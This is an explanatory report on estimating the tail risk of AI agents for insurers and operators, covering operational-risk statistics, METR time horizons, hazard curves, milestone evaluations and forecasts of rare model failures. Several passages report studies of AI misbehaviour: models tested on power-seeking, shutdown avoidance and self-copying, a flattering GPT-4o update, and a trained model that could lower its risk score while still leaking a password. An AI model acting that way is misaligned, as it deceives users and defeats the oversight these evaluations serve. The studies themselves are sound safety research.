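In *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, Shevchenko and Peters (2013) calculated how much data a bank would need if it relied only on observed losses. They assumed a lognormal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any Pareto tail, and counted an estimate as accurate if two standard errors were no more than 10% of it. Estimating the loss size that one loss in 1,000 exceeds took 140,986 observations. With 1,000 observations, the error was larger than the quantity itself. Basel II effectively required a bank with ten losses a year to estimate the size that one loss in 10,000 exceeds, which would take about a million losses, or 100,000 years of data.

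Actual bank losses were very unevenly distributed. Shevchenko and Peters reproduce a 2004 survey in which 23 US banks reported their losses to regulators. Among losses of $10,000 or more, one category, concerning clients, products and business practices outside the standard business lines, accounted for 0.4% of events and 67% of the money lost. Those were about 73 events a year, averaging roughly $80 million each. External fraud in retail banking made up a third of the events but less than 3% of the money. A bank with none of those 73 events in its own record would have had a very misleading view of its risk.

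Banks tried to make up for their limited loss data with other banks' losses and scenarios written by experts. But Shevchenko and Peters warn that external databases usually leave out companies that collapsed, so they tend to miss some of the worst losses. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the standard with the data available from any source. They found many of the problems insurmountable and proposed changing the rules instead.

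The choice of model also had a large effect. In *A Tale of Tails*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Dutta and Perry compared methods of modeling operational risk. They concluded that banks could model this risk, but that different models could give the same bank materially different capital requirements, according to *Boston Fed assess op risk models*, a news report on the paper. *Bank capital for operational risk* adds that small changes in the data have dramatic effects on the results.

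An agent's operator would face the same difficulty with much less data. At one failure per 100,000 payments, the payment agent fails 3.65 times a year, so its 1-in-1,000-year loss is roughly the loss that one failure in 3,650 exceeds. With a smallest loss of $10,000, that loss is $9.3 million if *a* = 1.2 and $2.4 million if *a* = 1.5. Raising the failure rate to the upper bound of 12 a year, with *a* still at 1.2, raises the loss to about $25 million. A plausible error in the tail index therefore changes this estimate more than a threefold error in the failure rate does.

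### Losses that hit many customers at once

Insuring many customers gives an insurer more losses to estimate from, but how well it spreads the risk depends on the tail index, *a*. Under the single-loss approximation, the 1-in-1,000-year loss for *m* independent customers grows as *m*^(1/*a*), while premium income grows in proportion to *m*. With *a* = 1.2, an insurer with 1,000 customers needs about 316 times as much capital as an insurer with one, or about a third as much per customer. With *a* = 0.9, it needs about 2,150 times as much, or more than twice as much per customer.

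Trout and colleagues warn that, if tails become heavy enough, each new policy will add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. In the Pareto model, this happens only when the index is below 1. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin raised similar concerns about diversification at banks in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (2006).

Even at *a* = 1.2, the saving disappears if all customers lose money at the same time. Leung and colleagues consider this accumulation risk, in which one shared cause such as a fault in a common model produces losses at many customers at once, the only truly new problem that AI poses for insurers. A hurricane also causes many claims at once, but it has a visible trigger and a measurable intensity that its damage grows with, and a faulty model update has neither. The largest possible loss grows with the number of customers, and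 Leung and colleagues expect that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover it.

According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. As an example of a shared change, they cite a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew a week later because it made the model too flattering. They also describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Some shared causes lie outside the technology. A single appeal ruling that widened developers' liability could raise the cost of claims at thousands of otherwise unrelated companies.

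It is less clear how strongly ordinary failures are correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* treats the correlation between agents on the same base model as close to one, and concludes that a company should add up their separate capital requirements with no discount for diversification. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that such agents can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. But two copies of the payment agent at different companies mostly receive different invoices, so one copy's mistake over an unusual discount would not usually coincide with a mistake by the other. A correlation close to one is a reasonable assumption for a faulty model update or a reusable attack, but is probably too high for most everyday errors.

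Trout and colleagues point to two limits on the damage. Providers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well against an outage because everyone notices it, but less well if the model keeps running and sends payments to the wrong accounts, since nobody switches until someone discovers the errors.

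### Caps on loss

If a company can cut off the tail, it may not need to estimate it. Software outside the agent can refuse any payment above a fixed amount, permissions can keep the agent away from other systems, and an insurance policy can limit what the insurer pays. If we count every loss above a cap *c* as a loss of exactly *c*, the average loss for any index other than 1 is

*θ*[1 + ((*c*/*θ*)^(1 − *a*) − 1)/(1 − *a*)]

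With a smallest loss of $10,000, this gives the following averages.

| Cap on each loss | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $23,700 | $28,500 | $35,900 |
| $1 million | $28,000 | $40,100 | $68,500 |
| $1 billion | $29,900 | $55,000 | $226,000 |
| None | $30,000 | $60,000 | infinite |

A cap of $100,000 makes the tail index much less important. The average loss is between about $24,000 and $36,000 for every index in the table, and 100 losses are enough to estimate it well. With *a* = 1.2, the cap reduces the average error of that estimate from about $36,000 to about $2,000. The operator still has to check that the cap works, but ordinary tests can show whether the software blocks a payment of $100,001.

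The cap has to be low to have this effect. With a cap of $1 billion, the average still varies more than sevenfold across the three indices. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) studies losses whose limit is finite but so high that the data appear to come from a distribution with an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo use a logarithmic transformation to remove the limit, fit the tail with extreme value theory, and transform the result back. Chen and Wang caution that simply imposing a bound on an infinite-mean model can give misleading results. Knowing a company's total assets does little to narrow the estimate, even if they are a true upper limit on what it can lose.

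A cap on each payment also doesn't limit the total. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, each capped at $100,000, could send out $100 million in a day, and a fraudster who knows the cap can split a large theft into many smaller payments. The company therefore also needs a daily cap on the agent's total payments, especially to new or recently changed accounts. If that daily cap is $200,000 and misdirected payments go unnoticed for 30 days, the company can still lose $6 million. Halving the detection time would reduce this maximum loss as much as halving the cap.

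Other losses don't depend on the size of a payment. Trout and colleagues mention coding agents that could permanently delete a company's code, voice agents whose financial advice could lead regulators to intervene, and lawsuits over deaths. The payment agent might leak suppliers' bank details, pay a company under sanctions, or fail to pay a critical supplier and halt a factory. A $50 payment could lead to a fine of millions. Restricting the agent's permissions removes some of these risks, since an agent that cannot read the full supplier database cannot leak it, but the agent needs some access to do its job. The payment cap makes the average direct loss easy to estimate, but the heavy part of the tail remains in the indirect losses, for which there is even less data.

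An insurance limit protects only the insurer, because the customer bears any loss above it. It also applies to one policy at a time. Trout and colleagues report that current limits are in the tens of millions of dollars. If one fault caused full-limit claims on 1,000 policies of $10 million each, it would cost the insurer $10 billion. Leung and colleagues find that Munich Re, which insures companies' guarantees about their AI models' performance, limits its exposure on each guarantee. They conclude that such limits do not solve the problem of shared models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes the equivalent problem inside a company, where every agent can stay within its own limit while the group causes an unacceptable loss. An insurer could cap its total payout for any one provider's failure, which Leung and colleagues expect some to do,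 but customers would then bear the rest of the loss.

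## Experiments on how risk grows with task length

Caps and insurance limits reduce the cost of a failure but not how often an agent fails, which depends partly on the length of its tasks. The earlier formula for the chance of failure over many steps assumes that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, stays constant. If the hazard rises during a task, long tasks are riskier than short tests suggest, and if it falls, they are safer. Several researchers have tested this by running agents on tasks of different lengths.

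### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, according to a fitted curve. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can stay in service. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could do them separately. By the same logic, the payment agent's record consists of 90,000 short tasks, however many days they took.

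METR's suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it mainly uses estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, describes the curve that it fits to these results:

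P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*t*₅₀)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *t*₅₀ and *β* that make the agent's results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

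*t*₅₀ × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

A failure in these experiments is a task the agent did not complete, and most such failures would cost little in practice. If the payment agent can't match an invoice and leaves it unpaid, METR would record a failure, but an insurer would probably see no loss.

### Where measurement stood in 2026

The best models now complete so many of METR's tasks that the suite can no longer measure them well. In May 2026, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lower measurements are imprecise too. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

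Results for the strongest models can depend on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change only improved the model's results. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon. The curve fits these failures badly, although they matter most for assessing tail risk.

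The human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizon for a single model, which a rater needs, is therefore less reliable than the trend across models.

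Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests in November 2026, and that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's own account of these evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

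Benchmark horizons may overstate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. This is one commentator's interpretation, but METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

### Constant and falling hazards

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

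A constant hazard would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ruined the whole. It would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at some doublings of length where it should square it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting errors, but also that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

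Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with time:

P(success) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

The scale *s* sets the overall failure rate. The hazard is constant if the shape *κ* is 1, and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In response, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. On this view, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

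In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve and METR's curve each fit better for seven models. The curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates, where most of the data lie, but diverge for very easy and very hard tasks.

### Extrapolating to high success rates

A 50% chance of success is too low for most business purposes, so readers may want to estimate a 99% horizon from the same curve. The table does this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, using typical values for the two shape parameters.

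| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, *β* = 0.8 | Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, about 1/310 under the log-logistic curve, and about 1/1,160 under the Weibull curve. The last two differ by a factor of nearly four, but the gap depends on the fitted parameters, and Ord gives a factor of 20. He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but accepts that the data do not support one over the other.

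METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% at a single task length takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure, more than METR's whole suite contains. Hamilton estimates that separating the two curves at failure rates around 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

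Such extrapolation can be badly wrong for the payment agent. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to check and pay an invoice, and the agent's model has a 12-hour time horizon. The three curves then predict that 0.5%, 1.8% or 3.5% of payments will fail, or between 5 and 35 a day. The agent has made 90,000 payments without a recorded loss. The difference arises partly because METR counts harmless failures, and partly because METR's tasks vary widely while the agent repeats one routine. For that routine, the agent's own record is far better evidence than its model's time horizon.

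Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for work of this length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

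### Why one curve fits several hazards

A time-horizon curve combines results from different tasks, which can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent succeeds at 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the success rate would drop from 47% to 22%. The actual drop is small because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at both lengths, so most of the drop comes from the easy ones.

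Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out its consequences. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and an agent completes it with probability

e^(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*w*)

where *w* is the shape of the hazard within a task. A value below 1 means that the hazard falls, and a value above 1 means that it rises. Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope *β* can come from any *w* of at least *β*, given a suitable spread of difficulty. A curve with a slope of 0.8 therefore fits a falling hazard (*w* = 0.8), a constant one (*w* = 1) and a rising one (*w* = 2) exactly equally well. Adding more tasks would not help, because the three versions predict the same success rate at every length.

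Running the same task twice can separate them. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one, which doubles the exponent:

e^(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*w*)

Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the success rate as much as making the task 2^(1/*w*) times longer, so the curve for two successes is the curve for one shifted toward shorter tasks by that factor. At the 50% horizon with *β* = 0.8, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if *w* is 0.8, 36% if *w* is 1, and 43% if *w* is 2.

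In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a lot in difficulty. These differences flatten the overall curve, so the hazard within each task must be rising faster than the curve suggests.

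### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of results from individual runs. The first covers 170 tasks, and the second, which follows the larger suite METR (2026) introduced in January, covers 228. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. For each model, Zhao estimated 1/*w*, which is below 1 if the hazard rises and above 1 if it falls.

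No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in the main analyses of either release, so the data don't support the view that hazards fall within tasks, though they don't rule it out. Some results point the other way. Zhao looked separately at frontier models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and compared runs from different batches to avoid faults shared by runs launched together. In the first release, the intervals for all five frontier models lay below 1, and GPT-5's was 0.12 to 0.54.

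The results from the second release are less clear. Only five of its ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.28 to 1.05, which is consistent with a constant hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models had intervals below 1, but none of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The evidence for a rising hazard in this release therefore depends on how METR obtained the human times, and Zhao could not establish why.

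All these results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from METR's data. The method assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It also assumes that METR's reasons for repeating some tasks more often than others do not distort the sample. Zhao tested for extra correlation within batches and found none, but the test would usually have missed a moderate amount. For the frontier models in the first release, a leftover correlation of about 0.57 to 0.77 between runs would have been enough to make a constant hazard look like a rising one.

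The remaining assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. *w* describes a hazard over time only if this holds, but METR never tests the same task at two lengths, and a four-hour task might simply be harder from the start. Zhao suggests cutting single tasks off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

Such an experiment would help operators decide whether to split long jobs into shorter tasks. When failures are rare, splitting a job into two equal, independent tasks would roughly halve the chance of failure if *w* is 2, but raise it by about 15% if *w* is 0.8. The payment agent starts afresh with each invoice, so the hazard within a task is little help in predicting whether its failure rate will stay the same for a year.

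### Clean sheets for multi-step tasks

Some losses require several things to go wrong in order. To rob the payment agent's company, a fraudster might need to register a fake supplier, create an order, get an invoice matched to it, and have the money sent abroad. Evaluators face the same kind of sequence when they test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task itself. Complete successes are rare, so they divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one, though every run may still fail.

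Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of *B* attempts, each of them one try at one milestone. Suppose there are *k* milestones and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If any failure erases all progress, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a run can start at roughly *B* different points, so the chance of completing the task is about

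*Bp*^*k*

If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, any *k* successes among the *B* attempts will do. There are about *B*^*k*/*k*! ways to choose them when *B* is large, which gives

(*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!

The second approximation requires *Bp* to be small.

This difference can greatly affect how much the yearly risk exceeds the monthly risk. Suppose a fraudster makes 100 attempts a month, needs four milestones, and succeeds at each attempt with probability 1 in 1,000. If failures erase progress, the chance of a theft is about 1 in 10 billion in a month and 1 in 800 million in a year, about a twelvefold increase. If the fraudster keeps progress, an exact calculation gives about 1 in 275,000 for the month and 3.4% for the year, about a 9,300-fold increase. An operator could prevent most of this growth by clearing out unverified suppliers and unfinished orders every month, which would force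 the fraudster to start again. The yearly chance would then be about 1 in 23,000.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalyse a published result from 2024, in which two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a test task. If the success probability at every milestone were 8.8%, the chance of forty failures in forty runs would be only 2.5%. At that level of confidence, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress. A computer-assisted calculation extends this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts.

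These budgets hold only if the chance of success at each milestone in deployment never exceeds the chance measured from prepared states, whatever has happened before, and the evaluation doesn't test this. Suppose 1% of deployments have a hidden flaw that makes every attempt succeed. Each milestone then appears to have a 1% chance of success, and completing a two-milestone task in two attempts appears to have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The actual chance is 1%, because both attempts succeed whenever the flaw is present. The calculation also fails if the agent learns between attempts or finds a route that skips a milestone.

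### Degradation over many steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) directly measures how failure changes with the number of steps. It covers 10,664 runs of nine models, from small open ones to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. In three of its four task families, the model keeps track of account balances, variables or edits to a string through a series of instructions. In the fourth, the model follows a hidden chain by using a tool to look up each link, so it can't plan the route in advance. Software checks every answer exactly.

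On the chain task, average success across the nine models fell from 80% at two steps to 64% at four, 29% at eight and 10% at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, scored 100% at both two and four steps, so an evaluator who stopped there would have had no warning that it would fall to 87% at eight steps and 13% at sixteen.

Mittal's main claim is that success follows a geometric law, *r*^*H*, where *r* is the reliability of each step and *H* is the number of steps. This law fitted the results better than a threshold or a straight line in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The paper also concludes that the hazard rises during a run, on the evidence that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But those averages include runs that had already gone wrong, so if agents rarely recover from an error, accuracy will fall even when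 the hazard is constant.

The Qwen2.5-72B results are better evidence that the hazard rises. All the success rates on the chain task are close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 runs in each condition. A perfect score at four steps in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%. Under a constant hazard, the success rate at sixteen steps would be at least 45%, well above the 13% observed. However, these results come from only one model on one artificial task.

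Mittal also projects success rates for longer tasks, but the projections don't follow from the paper's own figures. Using an average *r* of 0.61, the paper gives 42% for tasks of eight steps and 24% for tasks of 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No single value of *r* gives both projections, since 42% at eight steps implies about 0.002% at 100. The measured average on the chain task, 29% at eight steps, matches neither the projection nor the formula. Mittal may have projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results, so that a few very reliable combinations kept the average high. This would be the effect Zhao describes of mixing easy and hard tasks. Whatever the explanation, the 24% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how production agents will perform.

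Operators often shorten the history they send to a model to save money. When Mittal shortened the history, success fell faster with the number of steps than it did with the full history, so this practice could raise an agent's failure rate on long jobs. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be less affected.

The number of steps matters over months only if the steps depend on each other. When the payment agent makes an error on one invoice, it doesn't usually affect the next. But if the agent kept a running balance for each supplier, one mistake could corrupt every later payment to that supplier, and a year of work would resemble one very long task.

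### A 500-day simulation

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents on decisions that do depend on each other for that long. An agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can query the company's database. It can take any number of actions each simulated week. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, complaints and cancellations. Customers' tastes also drift, the economy moves in cycles, and competitors improve their products. If the company's cash falls below zero, the simulation ends in bankruptcy.

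Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Most models struggled to reach day 500 without going bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and even the strongest models did not consistently make a profit. A set of fixed rules that used no language model did better than all of them.

The timing of failures matters more for assessing short track records than the final ranking does. Mistakes in the simulation often show up late, as cancelled subscriptions and a damaged reputation. Claude Opus 4.8 at first built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5, but lost every customer partway through the simulation. Anyone rating the two on early growth would have preferred Opus 4.8. When decisions have delayed effects, a good first 90 days is weak evidence about the following year, even if the agent and its instructions stay the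 same.

Three runs are too few to estimate a tail risk. If a model survived all three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of bankruptcy would still be 63%. But simulated years take much less time than real ones, so an evaluator could do hundreds of runs. About 300 independent runs without a bankruptcy would lower that bound to 1%. The bound would apply only to the simulated market and the kinds of change that Chen and colleagues built into it, so an operator would still need evidence that the agent's real business behaves similarly.

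## Experiments that estimate failures too rare to see in testing

Even a fast simulation may not complete the three million clean runs needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million. Researchers have developed two ways to estimate a rate well below 1/*N* from only *N* tests. One is extrapolation, which measures how close each test came to failure and projects how close the worst case would come in a much larger deployment. The other is to make failures common in testing, through importance sampling or splitting, and then calculate how often they would normally happen.

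### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce a safe response on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given failure. An input that produced a safe response in a single test might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Measuring these probabilities therefore provides information about risk even when the model passes every test.

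To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test input and convert it to a score that rises with *p*:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of test inputs that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which analysts also use for large losses, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. They fit the line by least squares and extend it to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs expected in deployment. They then convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is their forecast for the riskiest of the *n* inputs.

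Suppose the payment agent's operator tests 1,000 invoices and estimates the chance that the agent would pay the wrong account for each one. For one invoice in 100, the chance is at least 1 in a million, and for one in 1,000, it is at least 1 in 10,000. On a plot of −ln(−ln p), where p is this chance, the line through these two points rises by 0.41 for every tenfold increase in the number of invoices.

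| Number of invoices | Score of the riskiest invoice | Chance that the agent misdirects it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 (one month) | −1.62 | 0.6% |
| 365,000 (one year) | −1.18 | 3.8% |

We can also use the same line to estimate the chance of any failure, by adding up the risk from every invoice. In this example, the agent misdirects about 1.3 payments per million on average, so the chance of a failure is 4% in a month and 38% in a year. If the operator had run each of the 1,000 invoices once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3,000 per million. But over 90% of the estimated risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of invoices, and the test set contains only about one of those. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the line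 beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

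Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These large misses concern very small probabilities, so they matter less, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. About 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

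Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence as a proxy for failure, because it can be calculated in a single pass through the model. Measuring the chance of any harmful response requires many samples per request. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest request would produce a harmful response more than half the time.

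Jones and colleagues' closest test to an agent's work used 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the test set had made a bad answer more likely than a good one, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

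Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments no more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, and they always drew test and deployment inputs from the same distribution. A month of inputs to the payment agent is 30 times the size of its test set and a year is 365 times, so both forecasts stay within that range. The yearly forecast is weaker mainly because a year is more likely to bring new kinds of invoice or a new model.

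### Why the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast error into three parts, two of which are noise and curvature. Noise arises because a different random sample of inputs would have different top scores and give a different line. With ten scores and the usual way of ranking them, it makes forecasts too high on average. Curvature makes the forecast too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster.

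The remaining part comes from kinds of input missing from the test set, which make the forecast too low. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the payment agent's invoices is a competent forgery. A test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a month of payments contains about three. If the test set has no forgeries, the line describes only the risk from ordinary invoices.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that this method can fail badly on real data. They used prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This may be partly because real prompts are more varied than those Jones and colleagues generated from a single instruction for each substance. An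 insurer can't assume that errors in such forecasts will overstate the risk.

### Training a model to be predictable

A better formula won't fix the forecast if the scores of common inputs contain little information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

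They tried this on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. Both settings included a rare, risky kind of input that the small test set usually lacked. Their training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 for the password and 14 for the grid, which made typical errors roughly eight and four times smaller. Training the password model directly to leak less, or correcting its forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. On the grid, simply training the agent to perform better worked about as well as their method, reducing the squared error by a factor of 15.

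A model can be predictable and still unsafe. For example, an agent that misdirected exactly 1% of every kind of payment would be easy to forecast but unfit for use. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this problem when they trained the password model without a safeguard, on a fixed split of the inputs. The model became easier to forecast, with the squared error falling from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%.

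The main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. With this safeguard, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct safety training. The safety gain probably comes more from the safeguard than from predictability. A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for the password and 3.2 for the toxic prompts. With this version, the highest chance of a leak fell by only 2.6 orders of magnitude on average.

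Training a model to lower a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The password score covered only the first token of a response, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer responses from each of several versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 responses, 170 of them after the first token, and the trained version never leaked it. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three it shows only that the leak rate is below about 1 in 2,700, and the evidence for the reduction of 40 orders of magnitude comes from the score alone.

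Few operators could use this approach, because most rent their models and can't retrain them. Retraining would also make the agent's existing track record less informative.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by testing an altered system in which that failure is common. Evaluators run the altered system *k* times and give each failure *x* a weight, which is the probability *p*(*x*) that the original system would have produced the same output, divided by the probability *q*(*x*) that the altered one would. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

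(1/*k*) × Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

On average this equals the true rate, as long as the altered system can produce every failure that the original can.

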